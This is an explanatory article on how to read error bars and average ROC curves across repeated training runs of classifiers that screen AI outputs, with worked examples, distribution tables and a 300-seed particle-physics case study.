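# Uncertainty in ROC curves from repeated training runs of classifiers that screen AI outputs

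## What the curve shows and what an error bar can mean

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a graph of how well a classifier tells two kinds of item apart at each possible threshold. Radar engineers devised it during the Second World War, and researchers in medicine, weather forecasting and machine learning have since adopted it. AI developers use it for classifiers that screen a language model's outputs. The classifier scores each output, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful outputs but also more harmless ones, and the ROC curve shows this tradeoff across all thresholds.

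An ROC curve belongs to one trained classifier. Training again by the same recipe produces a slightly different classifier, and so a different curve, because training involves random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and one complete training by a fixed recipe is called a training run, or run. Researchers often draw an error bar or a shaded band to show how much the result might vary. Bars drawn in the same style can represent several different quantities, and for the same eight runs the widest bar can be seven times as wide as the narrowest.

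### A curve from ten outputs

Suppose a classifier scores ten outputs, five that human reviewers judged harmful and five they judged harmless. The table sorts the outputs from highest score to lowest. Each row gives the two rates that result when the threshold is just below that row's score, so that the classifier flags that output and every output above it.

| Score | Reviewers' judgement | True positive rate | False positive rate |
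|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | harmful | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.91 | harmful | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.84 | harmless | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.78 | harmful | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.66 | harmful | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.52 | harmless | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.41 | harmless | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.33 | harmful | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | harmless | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.08 | harmless | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Both are zero when the threshold is above 0.97. As the threshold falls, each harmful output it passes raises the TPR by a fifth, and each harmless one raises the FPR by a fifth. Plotting TPR against FPR for the outputs in the table gives a staircase from the bottom left corner of the graph to the top right. The curve of a classifier that scored at random would on average follow the diagonal.

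A filter in use has one threshold, which puts it at one point on the staircase, called its operating point. At a threshold of 0.6, this classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would block one more harmless output without catching any more harmful ones.

The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes the staircase as a single number: the chance that a randomly drawn harmful output scores above a randomly drawn harmless one. The harmful output scores higher in 20 of the 25 such pairs that the ten outputs form, so the AUROC is 0.80. But the area gives every FPR equal weight, including rates such as 0.8 at which nobody would run a filter. A developer who is willing to block one harmless output in a hundred will care more about the TPR at an FPR of 1%. That can't be measured with five harmless outputs, because the FPR then moves in steps of 20 percentage points.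 Steps of one point require at least 100 harmless outputs.

The effect of a new seed depends on which part of the curve one reads. Suppose a second run, from a new seed, ranks the same ten outputs in the same order, except that the harmless output in third place moves above the harmful output in second. The AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.76. The TPR at an FPR of zero falls from 0.4 to 0.2, but the TPR at an FPR of 0.2 does not change.

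### What can differ between two curves

Two published curves for the same kind of classifier can differ for at least four reasons besides the quality of the recipe.

- The seed. A new one changes the initial weights and the order in which training examples arrive. Keeping the old one does not always reproduce a run: according to *Error bars*, a note for students of a machine-learning course at the University of Edinburgh, parallel scheduling on a graphics processor alters rounding errors, and the effect can be as large as that of a new initialisation.
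- The training data. Another team, or the same team a month later, would have collected and labelled other examples. Runs that share one training set cannot reveal this variation, however many seeds they cover.
- The test items. Ten other outputs would have given the same classifier another curve.
- The choice of threshold. If a developer fixes the score at 0.6 for all runs, both TPR and FPR move from run to run. If the developer instead sets the threshold separately for each run so that the FPR comes out at 1%, the variation appears in the TPR alone. And if the developer does this on the test items themselves, the reported FPR is 1% by construction, which it will not be on new outputs.

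Error bars can be too narrow when grouped test items are treated as independent. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of bootstrapping (estimating uncertainty by resampling the observed data with replacement). One resampled single video frames as if they were independent; the other resampled whole surgical videos and then frames within them. For a task of recognising surgical actions, the intervals from whole videos were 13.3 times as wide on one common measure. For outlining instruments, they were a little over twice as wide. Outputs from the same conversation, or from variants of one prompt, resemble each other much as frames from one operation do, so a test set of 5,000 outputs from 50 conversations may hold much less information than 5,000 independent outputs would.

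A related mistake is to treat observations within one run as if they were independent runs. Krishnamachari's tutorial for engineering and computer science students, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million packets in one run of a network simulator and then reports a tiny standard error with n = 1,000,000. The run is a single experimental unit observed a million times. The tutorial recommends reducing each independent run to one number and computing the statistics across those numbers. It gives ten seeds as the practical minimum and thirty as a comfortable number, and recommends substantially more for extreme percentiles.

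Even so, the spread across seeds on one test set depends partly on which items the set contains. Two runs that would do equally well over all possible outputs can get different scores on a finite set because they err on different items. The spread also leaves out any error that the test set causes in every run, for instance through an unusually easy batch of harmful outputs. Measuring how much each source contributes requires an experiment that varies seeds and test sets separately.

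### One set of eight runs, five bars

Take eight invented runs that differ only in their seed, with these TPRs at an FPR of 1%, in percent: 78, 79, 80, 81, 81, 82, 83, 84. For $n$ results $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the mean and the standard deviation (SD) are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Here the mean is 81 and the squared deviations add up to 28, so $s = \sqrt{28/7} = 2$ points. The SD measures how far single runs typically lie from their average. More runs make the estimate of the SD steadier but do not systematically shrink it.

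The standard error (SE) of the mean is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which for eight runs is 0.71 points. It answers a different question, namely how far the average of eight runs would typically move if someone trained eight new ones. It goes to zero as $n$ grows, even if the recipe stays as erratic as ever. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, puts the distinction in terms of dispersion for the SD and precision for the SE. He adds that clinical articles mostly report the SD and basic science papers the SE, so readers from different fields may come to an unlabelled bar with different habits.

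A 95% confidence interval for the mean widens the SE by a factor from Student's t distribution:

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1,\,0.975}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The factor is 2.365 for eight runs and 2.262 for ten. It exceeds 1.96, the value for a normal distribution, because $s$ is only an estimate, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. The interval gives a plausible range for the average over all possible runs. The 95% means that if a laboratory repeated the whole exercise of eight runs many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain that fixed average. The formula assumes independent runs and either roughly normal results or a large $n$.

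The next run is another matter. It deviates from the true average with variance $\sigma^2$, and the mean of the observed runs deviates from the true average with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The two deviations are independent, so the variances add, and the 95% prediction interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1,\,0.975}\; s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}.$$

A prediction interval gives a range for the next run's result. Unlike the confidence interval for the mean, it relies on results being normally distributed however many runs there are, because a single run's result isn't averaged with others.

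Finally, a percentile range leaves out equal shares of the sorted results at both ends, for instance everything below the 2.5th and above the 97.5th percentile. It does not depend on a formula for the shape of the distribution. The table compares the five bars, with a last column for 800 normally distributed runs with the same mean and SD.

| Bar | Subject | 8 runs (%) | 800 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
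| Mean ± 1 SE | precision of the average | 80.3 to 81.7 | 80.93 to 81.07 |
| 95% confidence interval | the average over all possible runs | 79.3 to 82.7 | 80.86 to 81.14 |
| Mean ± 1 SD | spread of single runs | 79.0 to 83.0 | 79.0 to 83.0 |
| 2.5th to 97.5th percentile | middle 95% of the observed runs | 78.2 to 83.8 | 77.1 to 84.9 |
| 95% prediction interval | the next run | 76.0 to 86.0 | 77.1 to 84.9 |

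Four of the eight runs lie outside the 95% confidence interval, which is not an error because the interval does not describe where single runs fall. The percentile range is limited at this sample size because it cannot extend beyond the lowest and highest observed runs. For any continuous distribution, the next run is equally likely to take each of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it falls between the lowest and highest of $n$ earlier runs with probability $(n-1)/(n+1)$. This probability is 78% for eight runs and reaches 95% at 39 runs.

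Percentiles can also be used to compute a confidence interval. Krishnamachari describes resampling the per-seed results about 10,000 times, computing the mean of each resample, and taking the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those means. This gives an interval for the average, not a range of runs. For the eight runs, the interval is roughly 79.7 to 82.3, somewhat narrower than the t-based interval because resampling underestimates the uncertainty with so few runs.

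The choice of error bar depends on how the result will be used, and the guides disagree about it. Krishnamachari recommends a confidence interval as the measure of spread. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (Motulsky, 2014), an editorial for pharmacologists, recommends a confidence interval for the precision of the mean, but the raw data, a box plot or the SD for variability. The Edinburgh note *Error bars* likewise advises the SD, and explicitly not the SE, for readers who want to know how much a future fit will vary. Separating precision from variability is the better approach for screening classifiers. A researcher who claims that one recipe beats another on average needs a confidence interval, ideally for the difference. A developer who is about to train a classifier once and deploy it needs the prediction interval, because they will have one run, not the average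 of eight. If the developer deploys an existing run, the seed is already fixed, and the remaining uncertainty is how that classifier will perform on outputs outside the test set.

### When runs do not follow a normal distribution

If runs follow a normal distribution, about 68% fall within one true SD of the true mean and about 95% within two. Many readers assume these shares for any SD bar. When the mean and SD are estimated from eight normal runs, however, the next run falls within one SD of the mean only about 62% of the time and within two SDs about 90%. For an arbitrary distribution, even with the true mean and SD, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 75% of runs fall within two SDs, and it gives no useful bound for one.

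A distribution is skewed if one of its tails is longer than the other. Rates near a ceiling tend to be skewed. For example, eight runs might have TPRs of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.85, which form a tight cluster just under 1 with a tail of lower values. The mean is 0.96 and the SD is 0.047, so a bar of one SD runs from 0.913 to 1.007. Its upper end is impossible, and its lower end is well above the worst run. The median, 0.98, and the middle half of the runs, from about 0.963 to 0.983, describe the cluster better, but they don't show the run at 0.85 either. An experiment with 300 seeds of a physics classifier can quantify how inaccurate SD bars are under skew.

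Heavy tails are harder to see, because a heavy-tailed distribution can be symmetrical. Most runs lie closer to the centre than under a normal distribution with the same SD, and a few lie much further out. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a convenient model, has about 82% of its values within one SD of the mean and 96% within two, so a check against the normal rule at two SDs would not reveal the heavy tails. But about one value in 160 lies beyond four SDs, compared with one in 16,000 for the normal distribution. For a safety filter, those rare runs may well matter most. Runs can also split into two groups, good ones and collapsed ones in which training failed, and then the mean may lie where there are hardly any runs.

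To show how much the choice of display matters, Motulsky plots one mildly asymmetrical data set six ways: every value as a dot, a box plot, the median with quartiles, the mean with its SD, the mean with a 95% confidence interval, and the mean with its SE. The first three show the asymmetry. The SD bar cannot show it because the bar is symmetrical by definition, and the confidence interval and SE bars do not show scatter at all.

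### How researchers label their bars

The checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, covers most of this. Under its guidelines, reprinted in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors should name the source of variation behind their error bars, explain how they calculated them and state whether each bar is an SD or an SE. For asymmetric distributions, they should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. Authors may use one-sigma bars if they say so.

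Papers that answer these questions still use very different error bars. *Robust Learning on Noisy Graphs via Latent Space Constraints with External Knowledge* (2025) reports the mean plus or minus one SD over ten seeds. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) shades the mean plus or minus 1.96 SEs over 20 runs. For results with the same scatter, that shaded region is less than half as wide as an SD bar, so a reader who thought they showed the same thing would think one method was much steadier. *FACE* (2025) gives SDs over five runs and treats the "±" sign as a clear label, although all these bars use that sign. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) averages over three seeds and has no error bars. An SE bar would not have helped much with three seeds because, as Motulsky points out, the mean plus or minus one SE is a 68% confidence interval in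 large samples but only a 58% interval at n = 3.

These are single examples, but systematic counts exist for medical imaging. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) reviewed 221 image segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference and found that 54.8% reported no variability of any kind and one gave confidence intervals. Of those that reported an SD, 61.7% did not specify how it was calculated. Among 46 surgical AI papers from the same conference, Reinke and colleagues found one with confidence intervals and one with prediction intervals. Their shorter screening of 89 papers from 2025 showed no systematic improvement in validation practice. Neither count covers safety classifiers, so the percentages may not apply to them.

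AI companies are no more uniform in how they report error bars. Ian Arawjo, who works on AI evaluation at the Université de Montréal, reviewed recent charts for *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Google DeepMind gave the accuracy of a mathematics system with standard errors. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, printed a "±" without saying what it represented. Anthropic wrote that its bars came from bootstrap sampling within problems, but not what quantity they showed. The research group Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. The only report he came across with 95% confidence intervals was from METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. These charts are one observer's sample rather than a census.

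Arawjo argues that developers should plot 95% confidence intervals by default because readers treat a one-SE bar as almost certain to contain the true value, when it does so only about 68% of the time. This is sound advice for benchmark scores of a finished model, but it needs some changes for repeated training. A score for one released model comes from one training run, so its error bar cannot include variation between seeds, however it is labeled. For a training recipe that someone will run again, a 95% confidence interval for the mean can look reassuringly narrow even when single runs vary widely.

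A two-line caption can remove the ambiguity: "Mean ± 1 SD of the TPR at 1% FPR over eight seeds; one training set, one test set of 2,000 outputs, threshold set for each run on separate validation data." With only eight runs, the author can also plot each one as a dot.

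## A physics classifier trained with 300 seeds

In *Classifying extremely imbalanced data sets*, Britsch, Gagunashvili and Schmelling (2010) trained a classifier 300 times with the same recipe but different seeds to check whether a one-standard-deviation bar on an ROC curve covers about 68% of runs, as is usually assumed. Their classifier selects particle decays rather than harmful outputs, but the check concerns only how results are distributed across seeds, so its logic applies to any classifier trained repeatedly.

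### The task and the error bars

The D0 meson is a short-lived particle that can decay into a pion and a kaon. LHCb, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, records the tracks that these particles leave. Most pairs of oppositely charged tracks do not come from a D0, and the simulated collisions that Britsch and colleagues used contained about 3,000 of these accidental pairs for every real decay. Their classifier accepts or rejects each pair based on 14 variables that describe the geometry, quality and motion of the tracks. Accepting a pair corresponds to flagging an output, where real decays correspond to harmful outputs and accidental pairs to harmless ones. The test set held 1,827 real decays and about 6.5 million accidental pairs.

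The classifier uses RIPPER, an algorithm that learns lists of if-then rules, such as "if the two tracks pass within this distance of each other and the pion has at least this momentum, accept". *Application of the rule-growing algorithm RIPPER to particle physics analysis* (Britsch, Gagunashvili and Schmelling, 2009), an earlier paper by the same team, describes the steps. RIPPER splits the training data in two, adds conditions to a rule one at a time using the first part, and removes weak conditions using the second. It then sets aside the examples the rule covers and starts the next rule. Small changes in the data can produce quite different rules, so the team added bagging. They drew many new training sets from the original one with replacement, learned a set of rules from each, and combined the rule sets' predictions by vote. The seed determines these draws and the random choices inside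 RIPPER.

This kind of classifier returns yes or no rather than a score, so it has no threshold to move. Britsch and colleagues instead varied the training penalty for accepting an accidental pair. A higher penalty produces stricter rules, and each penalty requires a new training run, so every point on their ROC curve is a different classifier. They chose this method deliberately, having also tried moving a threshold on averaged probabilities in a 2009 paper on a different particle. That threshold method could not reach FPRs below about 0.2% without rejecting everything.

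The resulting curve looks noisy because neighbouring points come from separate trainings. The paper points out that an ordinary curve from one scored classifier also depends on the training data, but its smoothness hides this. The paper demonstrates the effect on a second data set, about types of forest. The curve was fairly smooth when all points used the same training sample, but became visibly rougher when each point used resampled data.

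To compare recipes despite this noise, they trained ten classifiers with different seeds at each penalty. They plotted the mean FPR and mean TPR as one point, with the two SDs as horizontal and vertical error bars. Both rates need a bar because fixing the penalty, like fixing a threshold, lets both vary between runs. If the two rates were independent and normally distributed, each bar would cover about 68% of runs, but the rectangle that the two bars span would contain only about 47% (0.683 squared).

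### The result of the check

For the check, Britsch and colleagues fixed one penalty, trained with 300 seeds and did not average. For each run they counted the accepted accidental pairs and the accepted real decays (signal). Both distributions were asymmetric and had tails. They then compared the range containing 68% of the runs with the range within one SD of the mean.

| Accepted pairs | Range with 68% of runs | Mean ± 1 SD |
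|---|---|---|
| Background | 23 to 28 | 22.7 to 28.5 |
| Signal | 282 to 351 | 276 to 356 |

The two ranges nearly match. The authors did not conclude that SD bars are valid, however. They wrote that the match was "possibly by pure coincidence", and that because of the asymmetry and the tails the SD has no well-defined confidence level. Their conclusion calls the bars reasonable and practical, but says that they "cannot be interpreted as a confidence level". (What they call a 68% confidence interval is a percentile-type range of single runs, not an interval for the mean.)

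For background, the SD bar and the 68% range match partly because of rounding. The number of accepted pairs is a whole number, and both ranges cover the counts from 23 to 28, so they contain the same runs. The signal counts are a better test. There the SD bar is 80 decays wide and the 68% range is 69, so the bar contains at least 68% of the runs and probably somewhat more. A wider SD bar is expected from a distribution with tails, because distant runs increase the SD more than they move the middle of the distribution.

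The check covers one penalty, at the strict end of the curve. On the full test set, the mean of about 26 background pairs corresponds to an FPR of 4 in a million, and the mean of 316 signal decays to a TPR of 17%. The paper treats an FPR of around 50 in a million, more than ten times higher, as the most useful. The distribution across seeds may have a different shape at that rate.

All seeds shared one training set and one test set, so the bars leave out the variation that new data would add. With a new test set of simulated collisions, the number of background pairs accepted by any one classifier would vary with an SD of about $\sqrt{25.6} \approx 5$, compared with 2.9 across seeds, so the horizontal bar on this point leaves out the larger source of error. The vertical bar includes the larger source, because the number of accepted signal decays has an SD of 40 across seeds, and new test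 data would contribute an SD of about 16.

Runs on one test set can differ by less than the sampling error of that set because the runs mostly agree about individual items. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found the same pattern in 25 language models that differed in their pretraining seed and classified the sentiment of 872 sentences. All 25 models were correct on the same 82% of the sentences. The variance expected from drawing new sentences was 3.6 times the variance across the runs.

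### Was the match a coincidence?

Two numbers describe how a distribution departs from the normal one. The skewness $\gamma$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, measured in SDs, and is positive if the upper tail is longer. The kurtosis is the average fourth power of the same deviation. It equals 3 for a normal distribution, and the excess kurtosis $\kappa$ is the kurtosis minus 3. For distributions fairly close to normal, a standard approximation (the Edgeworth expansion) gives the share of runs within one SD of the mean as

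$$P(|X-\mu| \le \sigma) \approx 0.683 + 0.040\,(\kappa - \gamma^2).$$

Skewness appears only squared, with a small coefficient. Its main effect on the share of runs more than $k$ SDs above the mean is proportional to $\gamma(k^2-1)$, which is zero at $k=1$, so moderate skew has the least effect on either tail at one SD.

A gamma distribution with a skewness of 1, for example, is visibly lopsided, yet 70.6% of its values lie within one SD of the mean, with 15.1% above that range and 14.3% below. With 300 runs, that 70.6% would be hard to distinguish from the normal distribution's 68%, because the sampling error is about 2.7 percentage points. The skew is obvious at two SDs, where 4.2% of values lie above the range and none below.

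The match was therefore less of a coincidence than Britsch and colleagues suspected. Moderately asymmetric results often pass a test at one SD, so passing it is weak evidence that the SD describes the tails. Exact calculations for some textbook distributions show that the match would have been much poorer with stronger skew or heavier tails.

| Distribution | Within 1 SD | Within 2 SDs | More than 2 SDs above | More than 2 SDs below |
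|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 68.3% | 95.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Gamma, skewness 1 | 70.6% | 95.8% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Exponential | 86.5% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Lognormal, log-SD 1 | 90.9% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 81.8% | 95.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In the exponential row, the mean and SD are both 1, so the one-SD bar runs from 0 to 2 and contains $1 - e^{-2} = 86.5\%$ of values. The two-SD bar runs from −1 to 3 and contains $1 - e^{-3} = 95.0\%$. The lognormal distribution has a mean of 1.65 and an SD of 2.16, so even the one-SD bar extends below zero, where there are no values.

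All five distributions have between 95% and 97% of their values within two SDs, so a researcher who checked only that figure would find nothing wrong. At one SD, the last three bars contain far more than 68% of runs, so they are too wide for their usual reading. In the exponential and lognormal cases, every run outside the bar lies above it, which is the harmful side for an FPR. If an FPR is exponentially distributed across seeds with a mean of 1%, the bar goes from 0 to 2%, but about one run in seven blocks more than 2% of harmless outputs, and one in twenty blocks more than 3%. For a TPR near its ceiling, the runs outside the bar lie below it and let more harmful outputs through.

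The skew of real seed distributions depends on the classifier. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained image classifiers 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. With the longest training, the accuracies had an SD of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, or about nine SDs, which is close to the range expected from 60,000 draws from a normal distribution. With much shorter training, the SD was 0.56 points and the range was 6.6 points, or nearly twelve SDs.

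Jordan also found a likely reason for the difference. After long training, the errors on different test images were almost independent across runs, as if each image had its own fixed probability of being misclassified. A model based on this assumption predicted an SD of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 he measured. The sum of thousands of independent errors is close to normally distributed. After short training, some runs were better than others on all the images, and such differences in quality need not be normally distributed.

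A less favourable example comes from a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. Knopov and Shvai calculated a skewness of −1.80 and an excess kurtosis of 5.40 for the classifiers' accuracies. A minority of seeds led to markedly worse solutions. The SD was 1.36 percentage points, and the worst run was about 8 points below the median, or almost six SDs. If the accuracies were normally distributed, the worst of 1,000 runs would be expected to fall a little over three SDs below the median.

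### What an SD guarantees for any distribution

The guarantee that at least 75% of runs lie within two SDs is one case of Chebyshev's inequality. In its general form, for a true mean $\mu$ and a true SD $\sigma$,

$$P(|X-\mu| \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

A developer who worries only about a high FPR can use the one-sided version, Cantelli's inequality:

$$P(X-\mu \ge k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

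To prove it, let $Z = (X-\mu)/\sigma$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. If $Z$ is at least $k$, then $(1+kZ)^2$ is at least $(1+k^2)^2$. The average of $(1+kZ)^2$ is $1+k^2$, so $Z$ is at least $k$ with probability at most $(1+k^2)/(1+k^2)^2 = 1/(1+k^2)$.

The inequality allows up to 50% of runs to be at least one SD above the mean, 20% at least two and 10% at least three. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives the distribution that reaches the limit, which has only two values. For example, if 80% of runs have an FPR of 0.75% and 20% have an FPR of 2%, the mean is 1%, the SD is 0.5 points, and a fifth of runs are exactly two SDs above the mean. Results that split into good and failed runs can come close to this pattern.

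If a developer can rule out such a split, the limits become much tighter. For distributions with a single peak, Ion and colleagues prove a one-sided limit of $\frac{4}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{1+k^2}$ at distances of two SDs or more. This gives 8.9% at two SDs and 4.4% at three. These limits are still well above the exponential distribution's 5.0% and 1.8%, because they must hold for every single-peaked distribution.

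The D0 classifier accepted a mean of 25.6 background pairs per run, with an SD of 2.9. Cantelli's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, guarantees that at most 5% of runs accept 39 pairs or more. Assuming the distribution has a single peak lowers this limit to 34, and assuming it is normal lowers it to about 30.

These calculations treat the mean and SD as known, which is defensible with 300 runs but not with ten. *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart, 2015) describes a version of Chebyshev's inequality that uses estimates from a sample and approaches the classical inequality as the sample grows. It requires only that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution.

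### Rates always have a finite SD

Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite variance, and then an SD calculated from runs does not settle down however many runs there are. This cannot happen to a TPR, an FPR or an AUROC. A rate $X$ lies between 0 and 1, so $X^2 \le X$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = E[X^2] - \mu^2 \le \mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The SD of a rate is at most 50 percentage points, and it reaches that value only if half of all runs score 0% and half score 100%. For a mean FPR of 1%, the SD is at most about 10 points. The kurtosis is also finite unless every run has the same rate.

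Only unbounded quantities can have infinite variance. The logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, is unbounded because it goes to minus infinity as the rate $p$ goes to zero. A neural network's training loss is often unbounded too, because a single confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large. A developer who calculates an SD across seeds on one of these scales has no guarantee that the variance is finite, as it must be for a bounded rate.

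Hickernell, Jiang and colleagues (2012) note in *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* that no method gives exact confidence intervals for a mean without some assumption that rules out rare values large enough to dominate it. Bounded results satisfy that requirement, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval that is valid for any distribution. But with ten runs, the 95% interval extends 43 percentage points on either side of the mean, which is too wide to be useful for any classifier.

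In a simulation, Knopov and Shvai drew AUROCs from a scaled t distribution with three degrees of freedom and moved any value outside the range from 0.505 to 0.999 to the nearest end of that range. This changed at most three draws in 100,000 but lowered the variance by 3.4%.

### The SD is itself an estimate

An SD calculated from ten runs would come out differently for ten other runs. How differently depends on the kurtosis, because the SD is based on squared deviations, and a single distant run can dominate their sum. Hickernell and colleagues quote the exact variance of the sample variance $s^2$ for $n$ independent runs:

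$$\mathrm{Var}(s^2) = \frac{\sigma^4}{n}\left(\mathrm{kurtosis} - \frac{n-3}{n-1}\right).$$

For large $n$ the last fraction is close to 1. A small relative error in $s^2$ becomes half as large when one takes the square root, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(s)}{\sigma} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{kurtosis}-1}{4n}}.$$

Physicists who study collisions of heavy atomic nuclei use the same result, which *Error Estimation for Moments Analysis in Heavy-Ion Collision Experiments* (2011) derives this way.

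If runs are normally distributed, the relative error in the estimated SD is about 22% with ten seeds and 4% with 300. The collection of 1,000 image classifiers has a kurtosis of 8.4, which raises these figures to about 43% and 8%. Estimating the SD to within 10% takes about 50 runs if they are normally distributed, 185 with the kurtosis of the image classifiers, and 200 if they follow an exponential distribution. It takes over 2,800 for the lognormal distribution in the table above, which has a kurtosis of about 114.

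The formula fails for Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its SD is finite, but *Consistency of heritability estimation from summary statistics in high-dimensional linear models* (2025) notes that the kurtosis of a t distribution is infinite at four degrees of freedom or fewer. The sample SD still approaches the true value, but halving its typical error takes about eight times as many runs instead of the usual four.

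This matters for the D0 curve because the 300-seed check used a far better estimate of the SD than the bars, which each came from ten seeds. Even if a range of one true SD contains 68% of runs, a bar whose length is off by a fifth or more will not. Pooling the SDs of neighbouring points could have made them steadier, if the spread changes little from one penalty to the next.

With a long tail, an SD estimated from a few runs is also more often too small than too large, because most small samples contain no run from the tail. Knopov and Shvai calculated that ten runs from the collection of image classifiers have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds. They also tested a standard safeguard, an upper limit for the variance that should exceed the true variance 80% of the time if runs are normally distributed. When they estimated the variance from two groups of five runs, the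 limit exceeded the variance of the full collection only 61% of the time.

Skewed results affect averages much less than statements about single runs. Knopov and Shvai simulated a test of whether two training recipes have practically the same mean AUROC. The test calculates a standard error from the SDs across runs, and it should wrongly declare equivalence at most 5% of the time. With exponential or heavy-tailed seed effects and two to 12 runs per recipe, the error rate never exceeded 5.3%. With accuracies from the real image classifiers, it reached at most 5.5%, which chance could explain given the number of settings they tried. Researchers can therefore still use the SD to compare the means of two recipes when their runs are skewed.

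## Averaging whole curves and drawing a band

Ten training runs of one recipe produce ten ROC curves, which a paper usually summarizes as one average curve with a shaded band around it. Averaging requires a choice of which points on the curves to match. Matching points by FPR can give a very different average from matching them by threshold, even when every run is perfect. A band that covers 95% of runs at each single FPR may cover far fewer than 95% of whole curves.

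### Three ways to average

Vertical averaging takes the mean TPR at each FPR. Let $R_i(u)$ be the highest TPR that run $i$ reaches without exceeding an FPR of $u$. For $n$ runs, the average curve is

$$\bar{R}(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(u).$$

The two runs in the first section, which scored the same ten outputs, had TPRs of 0.4 and 0.2 at an FPR of zero and equal TPRs at all other FPRs. Their vertical average is therefore 0.3 at an FPR of zero and matches both runs elsewhere. Its area is 0.78, the mean of the two AUROCs (0.80 and 0.76), because the area under a mean curve is always the mean of the areas.

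Threshold averaging fixes the threshold instead. Each run has one FPR and one TPR at each threshold, and the method averages the FPRs and the TPRs separately across runs.

Pooling merges the scores from all runs into one list and draws a single curve from it, as if one classifier had produced them all. Hogan and Adams (2023) compare the three methods in *On Averaging ROC Curves* and note that pooling and threshold averaging give the same curve if all the test sets are the same size. Runs that differ only in their seed normally share one test set, so both methods give the same curve for them, but pooling doesn't show how much the curves vary between runs.

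A small example shows how far the averages can diverge. Two runs score the same four outputs:

| Output | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| harmful | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| harmless | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| harmless | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Each run ranks both harmful outputs above both harmless ones, so each has an AUROC of 1. The vertical average has a TPR of 1 at every FPR, so its AUROC is also 1.

Pooling gives four harmful and four harmless scores, which form 16 pairs. Run A's harmful scores, 0.9 and 0.8, exceed all four harmless scores. Run B's harmful scores, 0.4 and 0.3, exceed only the two harmless scores from run B. The harmful score is higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. The other four pairs compare a harmful output scored by run B with a harmless one scored by run A, a comparison no filter would make.

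Threshold averaging gives the same curve. At a threshold of 0.45, run A flags everything, so its FPR and TPR are both 1, while run B flags nothing, so both of its rates are 0. They average to (0.5, 0.5), which lies on the diagonal, where a random classifier would be.

### Why separately trained networks have this problem

An ROC curve depends only on the order of a run's scores. Adding 2 to every logit, or doubling every logit, would change the scores but not the curve. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its loss by making its scores more extreme, so the scale of the scores depends partly on when training stops. On outputs unlike the training data, one run's scores may also be higher overall than another's. Two seeds can therefore produce nearly the same ranking on different scales.

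Cross-validation has the same problem because it trains a separate classifier for each part of the data. Hogan and Adams cite earlier work finding that the scores of such classifiers are generally not comparable, and that pooling them can make the AUROC look much too low. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes a software package for ROC analysis, warns more generally that a pooled curve can mislead whenever a background variable shifts the scores, even if that variable does not affect how well the test separates the two groups. The seed is such a variable in repeated training.

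### Choosing an average for a filter

The right average depends on how the developer will set the threshold, as Hogan and Adams argue. A developer who resets it after each training run to get an FPR of 1% on validation data should average vertically. If the threshold is fixed at 0.45 in a product's configuration and stays there after each retraining, threshold averaging is correct. The point (0.5, 0.5) then reflects a real fault, because one of the two filters would block everything and the other nothing. But neither filter operates at that point, so the developer should also show the separate runs.

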